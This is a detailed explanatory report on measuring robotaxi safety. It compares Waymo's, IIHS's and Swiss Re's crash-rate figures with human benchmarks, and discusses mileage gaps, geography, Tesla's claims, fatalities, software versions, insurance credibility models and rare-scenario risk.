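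Another weakness of the accounts is that the companies write them, and NHTSA lets the companies redact parts as confidential. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the accounts and compared its answers with other fields in the same reports. The contact data showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model recognized this in only 7 of them from the text alone. When a report named a police agency in another field, the account often didn't mention the police, and the model then judged 46% of these crashes too minor to report. IIHS's human readers may have done better, but they relied on the same accounts.

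Teoh and colleagues themselves call the method unsustainable, because the number of crashes is growing too fast for people to read them all.

### The miles

IIHS and others have asked NHTSA to collect mileage as well as crash reports. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA replied that its crash-reporting order is an early-warning system for defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparison, and that adding mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates a particular defect. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for mileage reporting.

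For now, Waymo is the exception. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that the company has released its driverless miles by small map area, along with its crash data, since late 2024. As a result, nearly everything the public knows about driverless crash rates concerns one company, which had a good record to show.

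Jang's method compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it doesn't need the missing mileage and can include every operator. But it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers.

Human mileage is also an estimate. In the official figures IIHS used, driving in the Phoenix area fell from 24.3 billion miles in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024, while the number of police-reported crashes barely changed. The human crash rate therefore rose by more than a fifth, possibly because of a data error or a change in how the state reports data. IIHS kept the numbers and found that they made little difference to its overall result.

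Critics also object to counting the miles that Waymo's cars drive empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but in the IIHS count, 31 of Waymo's crashes, about half, involved an empty Waymo. Six of those 31 injured or may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard. Jang estimated that empty vehicles account for about 42% of the difference between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that cause injury.

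Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. It adds that airbags fire whether or not its car is occupied, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. The airbag figure shows that empty seats cannot explain most of the advantage, though they do explain some of the reduction in injuries. If Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often as its occupied ones, Jang's data suggest that the 82% injury reduction would be closer to 72%.

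Whether this is a bias or a benefit depends on the question. As Teoh and colleagues point out, putting fewer people at risk means fewer injuries, but extra traffic could offset this. Hubbard puts empty miles at 47.9% of Waymo's total in California, so Waymo drives about 1.9 miles there for every mile with someone aboard. If that ratio held everywhere, the reduction in injury crashes per occupied mile would be about 66%.

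Waymo miscalculates when it says that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, Waymo could drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if its passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, no human miles disappear and every Waymo mile adds some risk. The effect on a city depends on which trips the robotaxis replace, and crash rates don't measure that.

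### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but two vehicles crashed, or 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Now suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and hits somebody else's car. Its operator records 1 crash in 100 miles, because the operator's data don't include the other car's miles.

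The robotaxi has done exactly as well as the two human drivers, but it looks twice as dangerous when compared with the crash-level rate of 0.5. The right comparison is with the vehicle-level rate of 1.

The mistake is easy to make, because agencies usually publish the number of crashes rather than the number of vehicles in them. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. With a crash-level benchmark, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to about 68%. Kalra and Paddock's rate of 190 crashes per 100 million miles is also crash-level, so it is too low for judging a single fleet.

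Another option would be to count injured people, but the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash. The number of injured people per mile would also fall as a fleet grew, even if its cars drove no better, because more of its crashes would be between two of its own vehicles, and the same number of injured people would be divided by more fleet miles.

### The roads

A fair benchmark must also cover the same kind of roads the fleet uses. IIHS, like Waymo, left out freeways, which had 22% of the police-reported human crash involvements in its areas. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would lower the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it should. Removing freeway crashes but keeping freeway miles would have the same effect.

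Streets differ too. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, worked out human crash rates for whole areas from police reports. Waymo now adjusts them with a method by Chen and colleagues that gives each part of a city the weight it has in the fleet's own driving:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of fleet miles in the area) × (human crash rate in the area)

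If human drivers in a city have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown, their average is 3. A robotaxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5. If the fleet has 3 crashes per million miles, its rate matches the citywide human average but is 40% lower than the rate for human drivers on the same streets.

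The adjustment can raise or lower the human benchmark. Chen and colleagues found that the areas of San Francisco where Waymo's cars drove in early testing had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial service began, the cars spent more time in dense districts, and the adjusted benchmark rose to over 30% above the county rate.

Comparing Waymo's injury benchmarks with those of IIHS shows how much geography matters. IIHS did not correct for underreporting or adjust for where the fleet drives.

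| Human crashes with injury or death, per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's, without the underreporting correction | IIHS's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the Waymo and IIHS benchmarks are almost the same without the correction. In San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high. The adjustment that Chen and colleagues described explains only part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably because IIHS averaged over a wide urban region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas.

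Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco. Using IIHS's benchmark, corrected for underreporting, the reduction would be about 64%. Waymo's benchmark is the better match because its fleet drove mostly in the city, and IIHS acknowledges the mismatch in its own. But the San Francisco result depends heavily on the area the benchmark covers, so anyone who doubts the result has reason to check that area first.

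Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day, because official mileage figures are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, the benchmarks are too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

### Which human

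Critics say that a benchmark of average drivers, including drunk ones, is too easy to beat. Waymo replies that researchers have judged earlier technologies, such as automatic emergency braking, against the same average. Teoh and colleagues consider this benchmark as legitimate as a comparison with how well a human could drive, but they add that beating the average does not by itself make a fleet "safe."

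Removing drunk drivers from the benchmark would lower it. Suppose, for illustration, that they caused 20% of injury crashes while driving 1% of the miles. The benchmark would fall by about 19%, and Waymo's reduction would go from 82% to 78%. Waymo's crash rate would still be far below the benchmark, but a fleet with a rate only 15% below the original benchmark would have a higher rate than sober drivers.

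Newer cars have better safety equipment, so their drivers are a slightly harder benchmark. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which implies that the newer cars had about a fifth fewer injury claims than average.

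The most demanding comparison is with a driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger. Waymo models this driver as NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict") and uses the model to judge how well its software avoids collisions. The model cannot provide a crash rate, because no real person drives like that all the time. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be another natural choice, but Waymo says there is no public data on their crashes and mileage that covers enough types of crash.

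### The RAVE checklist

Because the comparison involves so many choices, researchers could reach very different percentages from the same crashes. In January 2024, a group from universities, insurers and companies met in Washington to agree on good practice. The resulting *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) has fifteen recommendations. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

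The most important step is to make the crashes and miles counted for the automated fleet comparable with those counted for human drivers. Where that is impossible, researchers should test how much the mismatch matters or choose the option that makes the automated fleet look worse, as IIHS did with its "maybes." They should also describe the fleet and its operating conditions, report uncertainty, and be careful about using minor crashes to draw conclusions about severe ones, because the two often have different causes.

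The checklist recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles between crashes, which can make very different improvements look the same. A fleet that goes 1 million miles between crashes, against a benchmark of 750,000, has 25% fewer crashes per mile, while a fleet that goes 500,000 miles, against a benchmark of 250,000, has 50% fewer. The gap is 250,000 miles in both cases.

Seven of the fifteen authors worked for developers, with four at Waymo, two at Cruise, then a competitor, and one at the self-driving truck company Torc. This gives critics some reason for suspicion, although the two IIHS authors later ran their own comparison and also found a large reduction. Waymo points to peer review and to its downloadable data, which let others repeat its calculations, but repeating a calculation does not test the choices behind it. *RAVE Checklist* does not prescribe particular data or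 methods, so a study could follow all fifteen recommendations with either of the San Francisco benchmarks. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that a mileage figure is not enough if the benchmark, the place or the operating conditions don't match.

### Tesla's comparison

Tesla's best-known comparison covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 feature that customers supervise. In late 2025, Tesla said on its website that drivers using the feature went about seven times as far between major collisions as the average American driver. Tesla counted a collision as major if an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and attributed it to the feature if the feature had been on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

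Counting crashes in which an airbag deploys is sensible, and *RAVE Checklist* suggests it as an objective way to make two sets of crashes comparable. But it misses most collisions with pedestrians, which seldom set off an airbag. Tesla's five-second window is also much shorter than the 30 seconds in the federal order. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla counts it as manual driving, which lowers the feature's crash count.

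The difference between the miles being compared is a bigger problem. Owners decide when to switch the feature on, and they can take over for the difficult parts of a trip. The feature's record then leaves out those parts, while the national average includes such driving, along with older cars and places where few people own a Tesla. Tesla also gives figures for its own cars driven by hand, which reduces the difference in car age but doesn't correct for owners choosing when to use the feature. Tesla reports the results as miles between collisions, the format that the checklist advises against.

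As with safety drivers, Tesla's figure also reflects the human supervisor, which is one reason the checklist mainly covers Level 4 systems. Outsiders also have less data to check Tesla's figure against, because the federal order does not require reports of Level 2 crashes that lead only to a tow or property damage. NHTSA also says that under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes filed Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

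Tesla has to report crashes involving its driverless robotaxis under the same rules as Waymo, but outsiders don't have the detailed mileage needed to compare the robotaxis properly with human drivers. To repeat IIHS's Waymo analysis for Tesla, researchers would need its driverless miles by city and year, separate from miles with an employee in the car.

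## What the driving record shows, and how far it carries to new software and places

Three sets of figures measure how often driverless cars crash, all for Waymo's cars. The largest is a dashboard that Waymo compiles from the crash reports it files with the federal government. It grew out of two papers by Waymo's researchers. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction at intersections.

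The insurance-claims study by Swiss Re and Waymo covers 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities and compares Waymo with insured human drivers from the same zip codes. It counts liability claims, which people file when they hold the other side responsible, so it mostly leaves out crashes in which someone else was plainly to blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the counts behind the percentages as nine claims for property damage and two for injuries.

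IIHS paid for its own study and needed no help from Waymo beyond the company's published mileage.

| Study and outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo's count | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, any reported injury | 271.3 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Waymo, airbag in any vehicle | 271.3 million | 79 | 436 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
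| Swiss Re and Waymo, property-damage claims | 25.3 million | 9 | about 75 | 88% | 77% to 95% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo, injury claims | 25.3 million | 2 | about 25 | 92% | 71% to 99% |
| IIHS, crashes people would report to police | 50.0 million | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 75% |
| IIHS, nonfatal injury crashes | 50.0 million | 14 | 74 | 81% | 68% to 89% |

IIHS published its own intervals. The others follow from the counts by the exact Poisson method and allow only for chance.

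The three results draw on overlapping data. The 25.3 million and 50 million miles are mostly the same miles, and both lie inside the 271.3 million. Their agreement is still reassuring because it shows that the result holds across different ways of counting crashes. Police records, insurance claims and three researchers' readings of crash accounts have different weaknesses, and it would be odd if all of them were biased in Waymo's favor by a similar amount.

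Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles behind the IIHS benchmark, but only about 10% of Waymo's miles. Weighting each city by its share of Waymo's miles, a check the paper doesn't report, changes the reduction only slightly, from 68% to 67%.

### Which crashes the cars avoid

The reduction is very uneven across types of crash.

| Injury crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
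|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |
| Sideswipe and other lateral contact | 12 | 68 | 82% |
| Hit by a vehicle from an earlier collision | 23 | 55 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 88 | 169 | 48% |

Intersections account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided. The cars do less well on front-to-rear crashes, which make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The reduction is smaller still, 41%, for front-to-rear crashes in which an airbag deployed. Without front-to-rear crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be 89%.

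A driver can avoid running into the car ahead but has much less control over being hit from behind. Teoh and colleagues analyzed these two kinds of crash separately. Per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, but that figure is based on 13 crashes, and its uncertainty interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

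Jang's comparison of crash types found a similar imbalance across all operators of driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times for each time they were struck (interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers is 1, since every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

Applying that ratio to Waymo's dashboard gives a rough estimate of how often its cars were hit from behind, which the dashboard doesn't show. Waymo's car would have been in front in about 79 of the 88 front-to-rear injury crashes. Human drivers would have been in front in half of their 169, or about 85. So Waymo's cars seem to be hit from behind in injury crashes about as often per mile as human-driven cars. Nearly all of the 48% reduction comes from Waymo's cars rear-ending other vehicles less often.

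Waymo's own airbags deployed in only about 13 of the 79 airbag crashes, and in the rest the airbag was in another vehicle. Waymo's airbags deployed at a rate 95% lower than the human rate for a driver's own car.

It is unclear whether self-driving cars contribute to rear-end collisions by braking oddly. For *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, a reporter read Waymo's accounts of 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, half the time while it waited at a stop sign or a light. The reporter thought a couple of the others might have happened after the Waymo braked for something that wasn't there. Jang found that automated vehicles were standing still in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven ones, and took this as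 a sign that unusual stops are not the cause. But a car that brakes sharply is still moving when the driver behind hits it, so the figure doesn't rule out odd braking.

For the other crash types, Jang's comparison also supports Waymo's dashboard. It compares 828 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, across all operators, with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. If Waymo's rates are right, crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path should make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and so should single-vehicle crashes. Jang found that the driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share for turning crashes and 0.19 to 0.56 times for single-vehicle crashes, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count.

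The evidence on cyclists is weaker than the 86% figure makes it look. IIHS found three driverless Waymo crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above the human rate, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. Three crashes are too few to confirm or contradict the dashboard's nine against 65.

### Why the cities differ

| Injury crashes, from Waymo's dashboard | Miles | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
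|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 52 | 180 | 71% | 62% to 78% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 55 | 553 | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 58 | 167 | 65% | 55% to 74% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 11 | 68 | 84% | 71% to 92% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 7 | 56 | 87% | 74% to 95% |

Waymo's rate varies fairly little between cities, from 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human benchmark varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The difference in percentage reduction between cities therefore depends more on the human drivers than on the robotaxis. San Francisco has the largest reduction because its benchmark is so high, while Waymo's rate there is no better than its average.

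IIHS reported only a 35% reduction in San Francisco, where Waymo had 25 crashes compared with about 38 expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 58%. IIHS's estimate is lower than Waymo's 90% partly because IIHS counted every crash that people would normally report, while Waymo's figure covers only crashes with injuries. In the same IIHS data, Waymo had five injury crashes in San Francisco, 76% below the human rate.

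Differences in police records probably explain part of the jump from 35% to 76%. Injuries occurred in 53% of the human-driver crashes that IIHS took from the San Francisco area, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is more likely because fewer minor Bay Area crashes reach the records than because crashes there are so much more harmful. California has a higher damage threshold for reporting than Arizona, which accounts for some of the missing crashes. Their absence would make the human rate for all crashes too low in San Francisco and Waymo's advantage too small. The remaining gap is mostly because IIHS averaged its benchmark over a much wider region than the city itself.

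IIHS reported that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 crashes over that distance. The interval runs from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate, so the result doesn't show whether Waymo was safer or less safe than human drivers. Waymo has since driven 38 times as far in Austin.

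### Deaths

Federal records show no fatal crash involving a Level 4 vehicle from July 2021 to the end of 2024, according to Teoh and colleagues. The test car from the ride-hailing company Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel. Since then, at least three people have died in crashes involving driverless cars in the United States, all of them Waymo's:

- In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
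- In September 2025, a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car turned off the road to park. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in the hospital, as Understanding AI describes.
- In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police quoted in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

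In each account, a human made the first mistake. That matters for blame, but the crashes should still be counted, because the human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver did nothing wrong.

Dallas is outside the five areas on Waymo's dashboard. The first two deaths are probably among the dashboard's three crashes with "serious injury or worse".

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a separate result on deaths, and the IIHS data can be used to check this. Between 2021 and 2024, human drivers in the IIHS study areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of non-freeway driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, mainly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, compared with Waymo's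 two.

Two deaths is a third of the six expected at the human rate, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 6% chance of two or fewer, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The confidence interval for the fleet's true rate runs from 96% below the human rate to 21% above it. Waymo is right that the evidence falls short of significance, though not by much, and one more death in the same miles would weaken it considerably.

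### Other operators

Nobody outside the companies can calculate a crash rate for any other driverless fleet, because outsiders don't have the mileage. IIHS counted 50 crashes of the kind people normally report to the police involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, 41 of them with no driver aboard. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023. The same study counted 10 crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and 10 for all the others combined. These counts mostly reflect fleet size.

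A few comparisons don't require mileage data. The researchers judged that a Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of its driverless crashes (22%), compared with ten (16%) for Waymo. These counts are too small to distinguish the companies. Jang repeated the rear-end analysis without Waymo and got a ratio of 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45. Other companies' cars probably hit the vehicle ahead less often than vehicles behind hit them, but the interval is too wide to conclude much more.

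Understanding AI found that Zoox reported five injury crashes for the seven months to March 2026 and May Mobility reported two. May Mobility runs small shuttle services, some with an employee at the wheel. In one of May Mobility's crashes, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, and the car hit a fire hydrant. Tesla reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders cannot tell what happened.

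The largest gap in the record is in China. Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had passed 118 million driverless miles, more than two fifths of Waymo's total in June. China publishes no crash data for these cars, and Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove posts about their crashes. A worldwide count of deaths involving driverless cars is therefore impossible.

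### One average for many versions of the software

Waymo's totals combine every driverless mile since the start, although the company keeps changing the software. Waymo says that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking have long pooled different versions and even different manufacturers' systems.

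The comparison with emergency braking is weaker than it sounds. Emergency braking acts briefly in a few situations, and if a version is bad, a human still handles the rest of the drive. A self-driving system has no human driver as a backup, and an update can reach the whole fleet.

Outsiders cannot break down the driving record by software release. Only three version names appear in the 648 recent Waymo crash reports that Jang used for the insurance model, and one covers about 99% of them.

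The record can be split by date because Waymo published the same figures through December 2025. The record then covered 170.7 million miles. Waymo added another 100.6 million within six months, more than a third of today's total. Subtracting the older figures from the newer ones gives a result for the added miles alone. The counts are approximate because Waymo rounds its percentages.

| | Record through December 2025 | Added by June 2026 |
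|---|---|---|
| Miles | 170.7 million | 100.6 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 82% |
| Reduction in airbag crashes | 83% | 80% |
| Serious crashes, against the number expected | 3 against 38 | 0 against 20 |

Waymo's more recent driving was about as good as its earlier driving, so the average clearly doesn't depend on old miles to look good. The recent record may even be better for serious crashes, although Waymo may still be waiting for police reports on some of the latest ones. The added miles include all 8.6 million from Atlanta, which the December figures left out.

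Six months is still long enough for the public figures to hide a temporary software problem. Suppose a bad update doubled the rate of injury crashes for four weeks before Waymo noticed. The fleet would drive about 16 million miles in that time and have about 21 injury crashes instead of 11. The overall reduction shown on the dashboard would slip only from 82% to 81%, which is too small a change to draw attention. Waymo could detect the problem in its own data for those four weeks, because a count that high would have well under a 1% chance of arising with the old software. But even Waymo could not detect a doubled rate of serious crashes, since it would still produce fewer than one such crash in those four weeks.

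### New roads, weather and cities

The strongest evidence that the record carries over to new places is that it has done so before. Waymo (2026) reported its first results for Atlanta, where its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, whom Waymo quoted, said the consistency across locations supports the conclusions. The consistency does support them, but Waymo chose the five cities and decided when its cars were ready for them, so its success there is weaker evidence about a sixth city than success in five randomly chosen cities would be.

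A fleet might also do worse at first in a new city and improve with experience. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, which is consistent with that pattern. But these rates are based on 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so chance could also explain the drop.

Applying the driving record to faster roads is a bigger extrapolation than applying it to another city. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. None of Waymo's happened on a road with a limit above 45 mph. The dashboard has no freeway results, so there is no public crash rate to weigh against the problems that have come up on freeways, such as those behind the recall described in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

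Neither side of the comparison includes driving in snow. Waymo was operating in Denver by August 2026. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that a driver there hit one of its cars from behind that month while the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian. Summer driving in Denver provides no evidence of how the cars perform there in winter.

The dashboard also leaves out cities where serious crashes have already happened. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's federal report of a July 2026 collision in Las Vegas. An SUV clipped a slowing Waymo from behind, struck a utility pole and rolled back into the Waymo, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes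 a collision in Miami Beach the same month, in which a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, who was seriously hurt, and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo.

According to both reports, other drivers started the collisions. But two such crashes happened in one month outside the areas where Waymo lists three in its entire history, which shows how much the choice of cities can matter. Waymo's label of "serious" may not match the police classification that the dashboard uses, and nobody can say whether the rate in Las Vegas and Miami is high without knowing the mileage there.

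### How an insurer might discount the old miles

An insurer has to set a price before a fleet has much of a record in a city. Jang's insurance model, from June 2026, starts from credibility theory, the method actuaries use to blend a small group's own record with that of a larger pool:

estimate = Z × (city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (pooled rate)

Z = E / (E + K)

E is the number of miles driven in the city. K is large if chance explains most of the variation between cities and small if the cities really differ. The more miles driven there, the closer Z gets to 1 and the less the pool matters.

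Jang applied this to crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026, most of them minor. Across four cities, there were 5.59 per million miles. Austin had 74 crashes in an estimated 7.29 million miles, or 10.15 per million, and its weight Z came to 0.115. The estimate for Austin is therefore

0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59 = 6.1

An insurer would treat Austin as about 10% worse than average rather than 80% worse. Jang's weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, the distance a fleet must drive in one city before its record there counts as much as the pooled record.

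The example also gives a reason for caution, because Austin's raw rate was probably too high. Waymo doesn't publish mileage for that exact period, so Jang divided an estimated total among the cities by their shares of all earlier driving. This understated Austin's mileage, which was growing much faster than the other cities'. Waymo's two sets of figures suggest that its cars drove at least 11 or 12 million miles there in those months, which would put Austin's own rate at about 6. The blended estimate was closer to the truth than the raw one because it gave little weight to Austin's raw rate.

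This simple version treats every city in the pool as equally relevant. The full model gives more weight to cities with similar roads, population density, travel habits and human crash rates, and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Denver and Austin score 0.76. If Austin were the only city with a record, Denver's forecast would differ from the average by 76% as much as Austin's rate does, measured on a logarithmic scale. The variance due to differences between cities would fall only to 1 − 0.76², or 42%, of its original value. If the score were 0, Austin's record would not change the estimate of how Denver differs from the average.

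| City without a record in the model | Most similar city | Forecast crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | Austin (0.76) | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | San Francisco (0.87) | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | San Francisco (0.80) | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.3 |

The intervals are useful for their width. The upper bound for Miami is about 250 times the lower bound, despite 116 million miles of driving elsewhere.

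The forecasts are hard to believe, since all three are far below the rate in any city where Waymo's cars have driven. Jang's formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. The model estimates that the version in nearly all the reports multiplies the crash rate by about six, and including that effect would raise Denver's forecast to about 6 crashes per million miles, close to the pooled rate. Denver also gets the narrowest interval of the three, although the model's weather data cover rain and fog but not snow, so its similarity score can't account for differences in snow.

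Jang tested the model by leaving out each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Using one average rate for every city did very badly, which confirms that places differ. But the similarity scores did no better than assuming that cities vary. Jang calculated that it would take about twelve cities to show whether the scores help. Waymo was operating in 13 areas by November 2026, but its dashboard gives miles for only five.

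## How rare scenarios enter an average

A fleet's death rate adds up the risk from every kind of situation its cars meet, including situations they have not met yet:

death rate = sum over all kinds of scenario of f × p × s

Here f is how often the fleet encounters the scenario per mile, p is the probability that an encounter ends in a fatal crash, and s is the average number of deaths in such a crash. For a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, f is fairly high and p is low. For a collapsed bridge at night, f is tiny and p may be close to 1.

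Safety engineers break p down further. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a truck with ice on its roof. The car behind can barely detect the ice, so it leaves no extra distance. The ice then falls and injures someone. Each step has a probability that depends on the steps before it, and multiplying these probabilities gives the risk from that chain of events. A badly planned swerve to avoid the ice is a different chain and needs its own term in the sum.

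Putze and colleagues found that a worked example in ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a breakdown, covers only one chain of events and omits the step of summing over several. Their formula includes the sum, but it assumes that harm comes only from chains somebody has already identified, so it leaves out the risk from any others. The terms also depend on the car's choices, since a robotaxi that chooses highways more often will spend more time behind trucks.

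Another approach, proposed in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), is to require that no type of scenario cause harm of a given severity more often than a fixed rate. This catches a dangerous scenario that a good average would hide, but it doesn't limit the number of scenarios. If the limit for each scenario is a hundredth of the human death rate, a hundred scenarios that only just pass add up to the human rate.

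### Which terms past miles can measure

A scenario that comes up once per 100 million miles and always kills one person adds 1 death per 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate of 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. Over Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles, the cars should have met this scenario 2.7 times on average. The chance that they never met it is e^(−2.7), or about 7%.

| Scenario, always fatal to one person | Deaths added per 100 million miles | Expected meetings in 271.3 million miles | Chance of no meeting |
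|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 10 million miles | 10 | 27 | Practically zero |
| Once per 100 million miles | 1 | 2.7 | 7% |
| Once per billion miles | 0.1 | 0.27 | 76% |
| Once per 10 billion miles | 0.01 | 0.027 | 97% |
| A hundred different kinds, each once per 10 billion miles | 1 | 2.7 in total | 7% |

A scenario that comes up once per million miles and is fatal one time in a hundred also adds 1 death per 100 million miles. The chance of a record without a death is again 7%, because it depends only on f × p. But the fleet would have encountered this scenario about 271 times, so the developer would know f to within about 12% and could study all the encounters that ended harmlessly. For a scenario that comes up once per billion miles, Waymo's driving record probably contains no information about f or p.

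Rare scenarios also make most fleets look safer than they are. With the once-per-billion scenario, 76% of fleets with Waymo's mileage would have no deaths from it, so its estimated contribution would be zero. The other 24% would have at least one death, or at least 0.37 per 100 million miles, which is nearly four times the true figure. The estimates would average out to the true figure across many such fleets.

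Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar point with the Powerball lottery in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A million tickets will almost certainly not include a jackpot winner, because the odds are 1 in 292 million. If the jackpot is $300 million, it adds about a dollar to each ticket's expected value, but the average payout from a million tickets would leave that dollar out.

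The human benchmark has much less of this problem because it covers so much driving. IIHS used 222 billion miles of human driving, enough for a scenario that occurs once every 10 billion miles to come up about 22 times.

### The heavy tail

Together, the hundred rare kinds in the table do as much harm as the single scenario that comes up once per 100 million miles, so a fleet's death count is equally likely to reveal either problem. One successful fix eliminates the single scenario, but fixing one of the hundred kinds after it appears removes only 1% of the risk. Even if every fix worked the first time, the fleet would have to drive about 6.9 billion miles to halve the total, which would take 33 years at Waymo's pace of 4 million miles a week.

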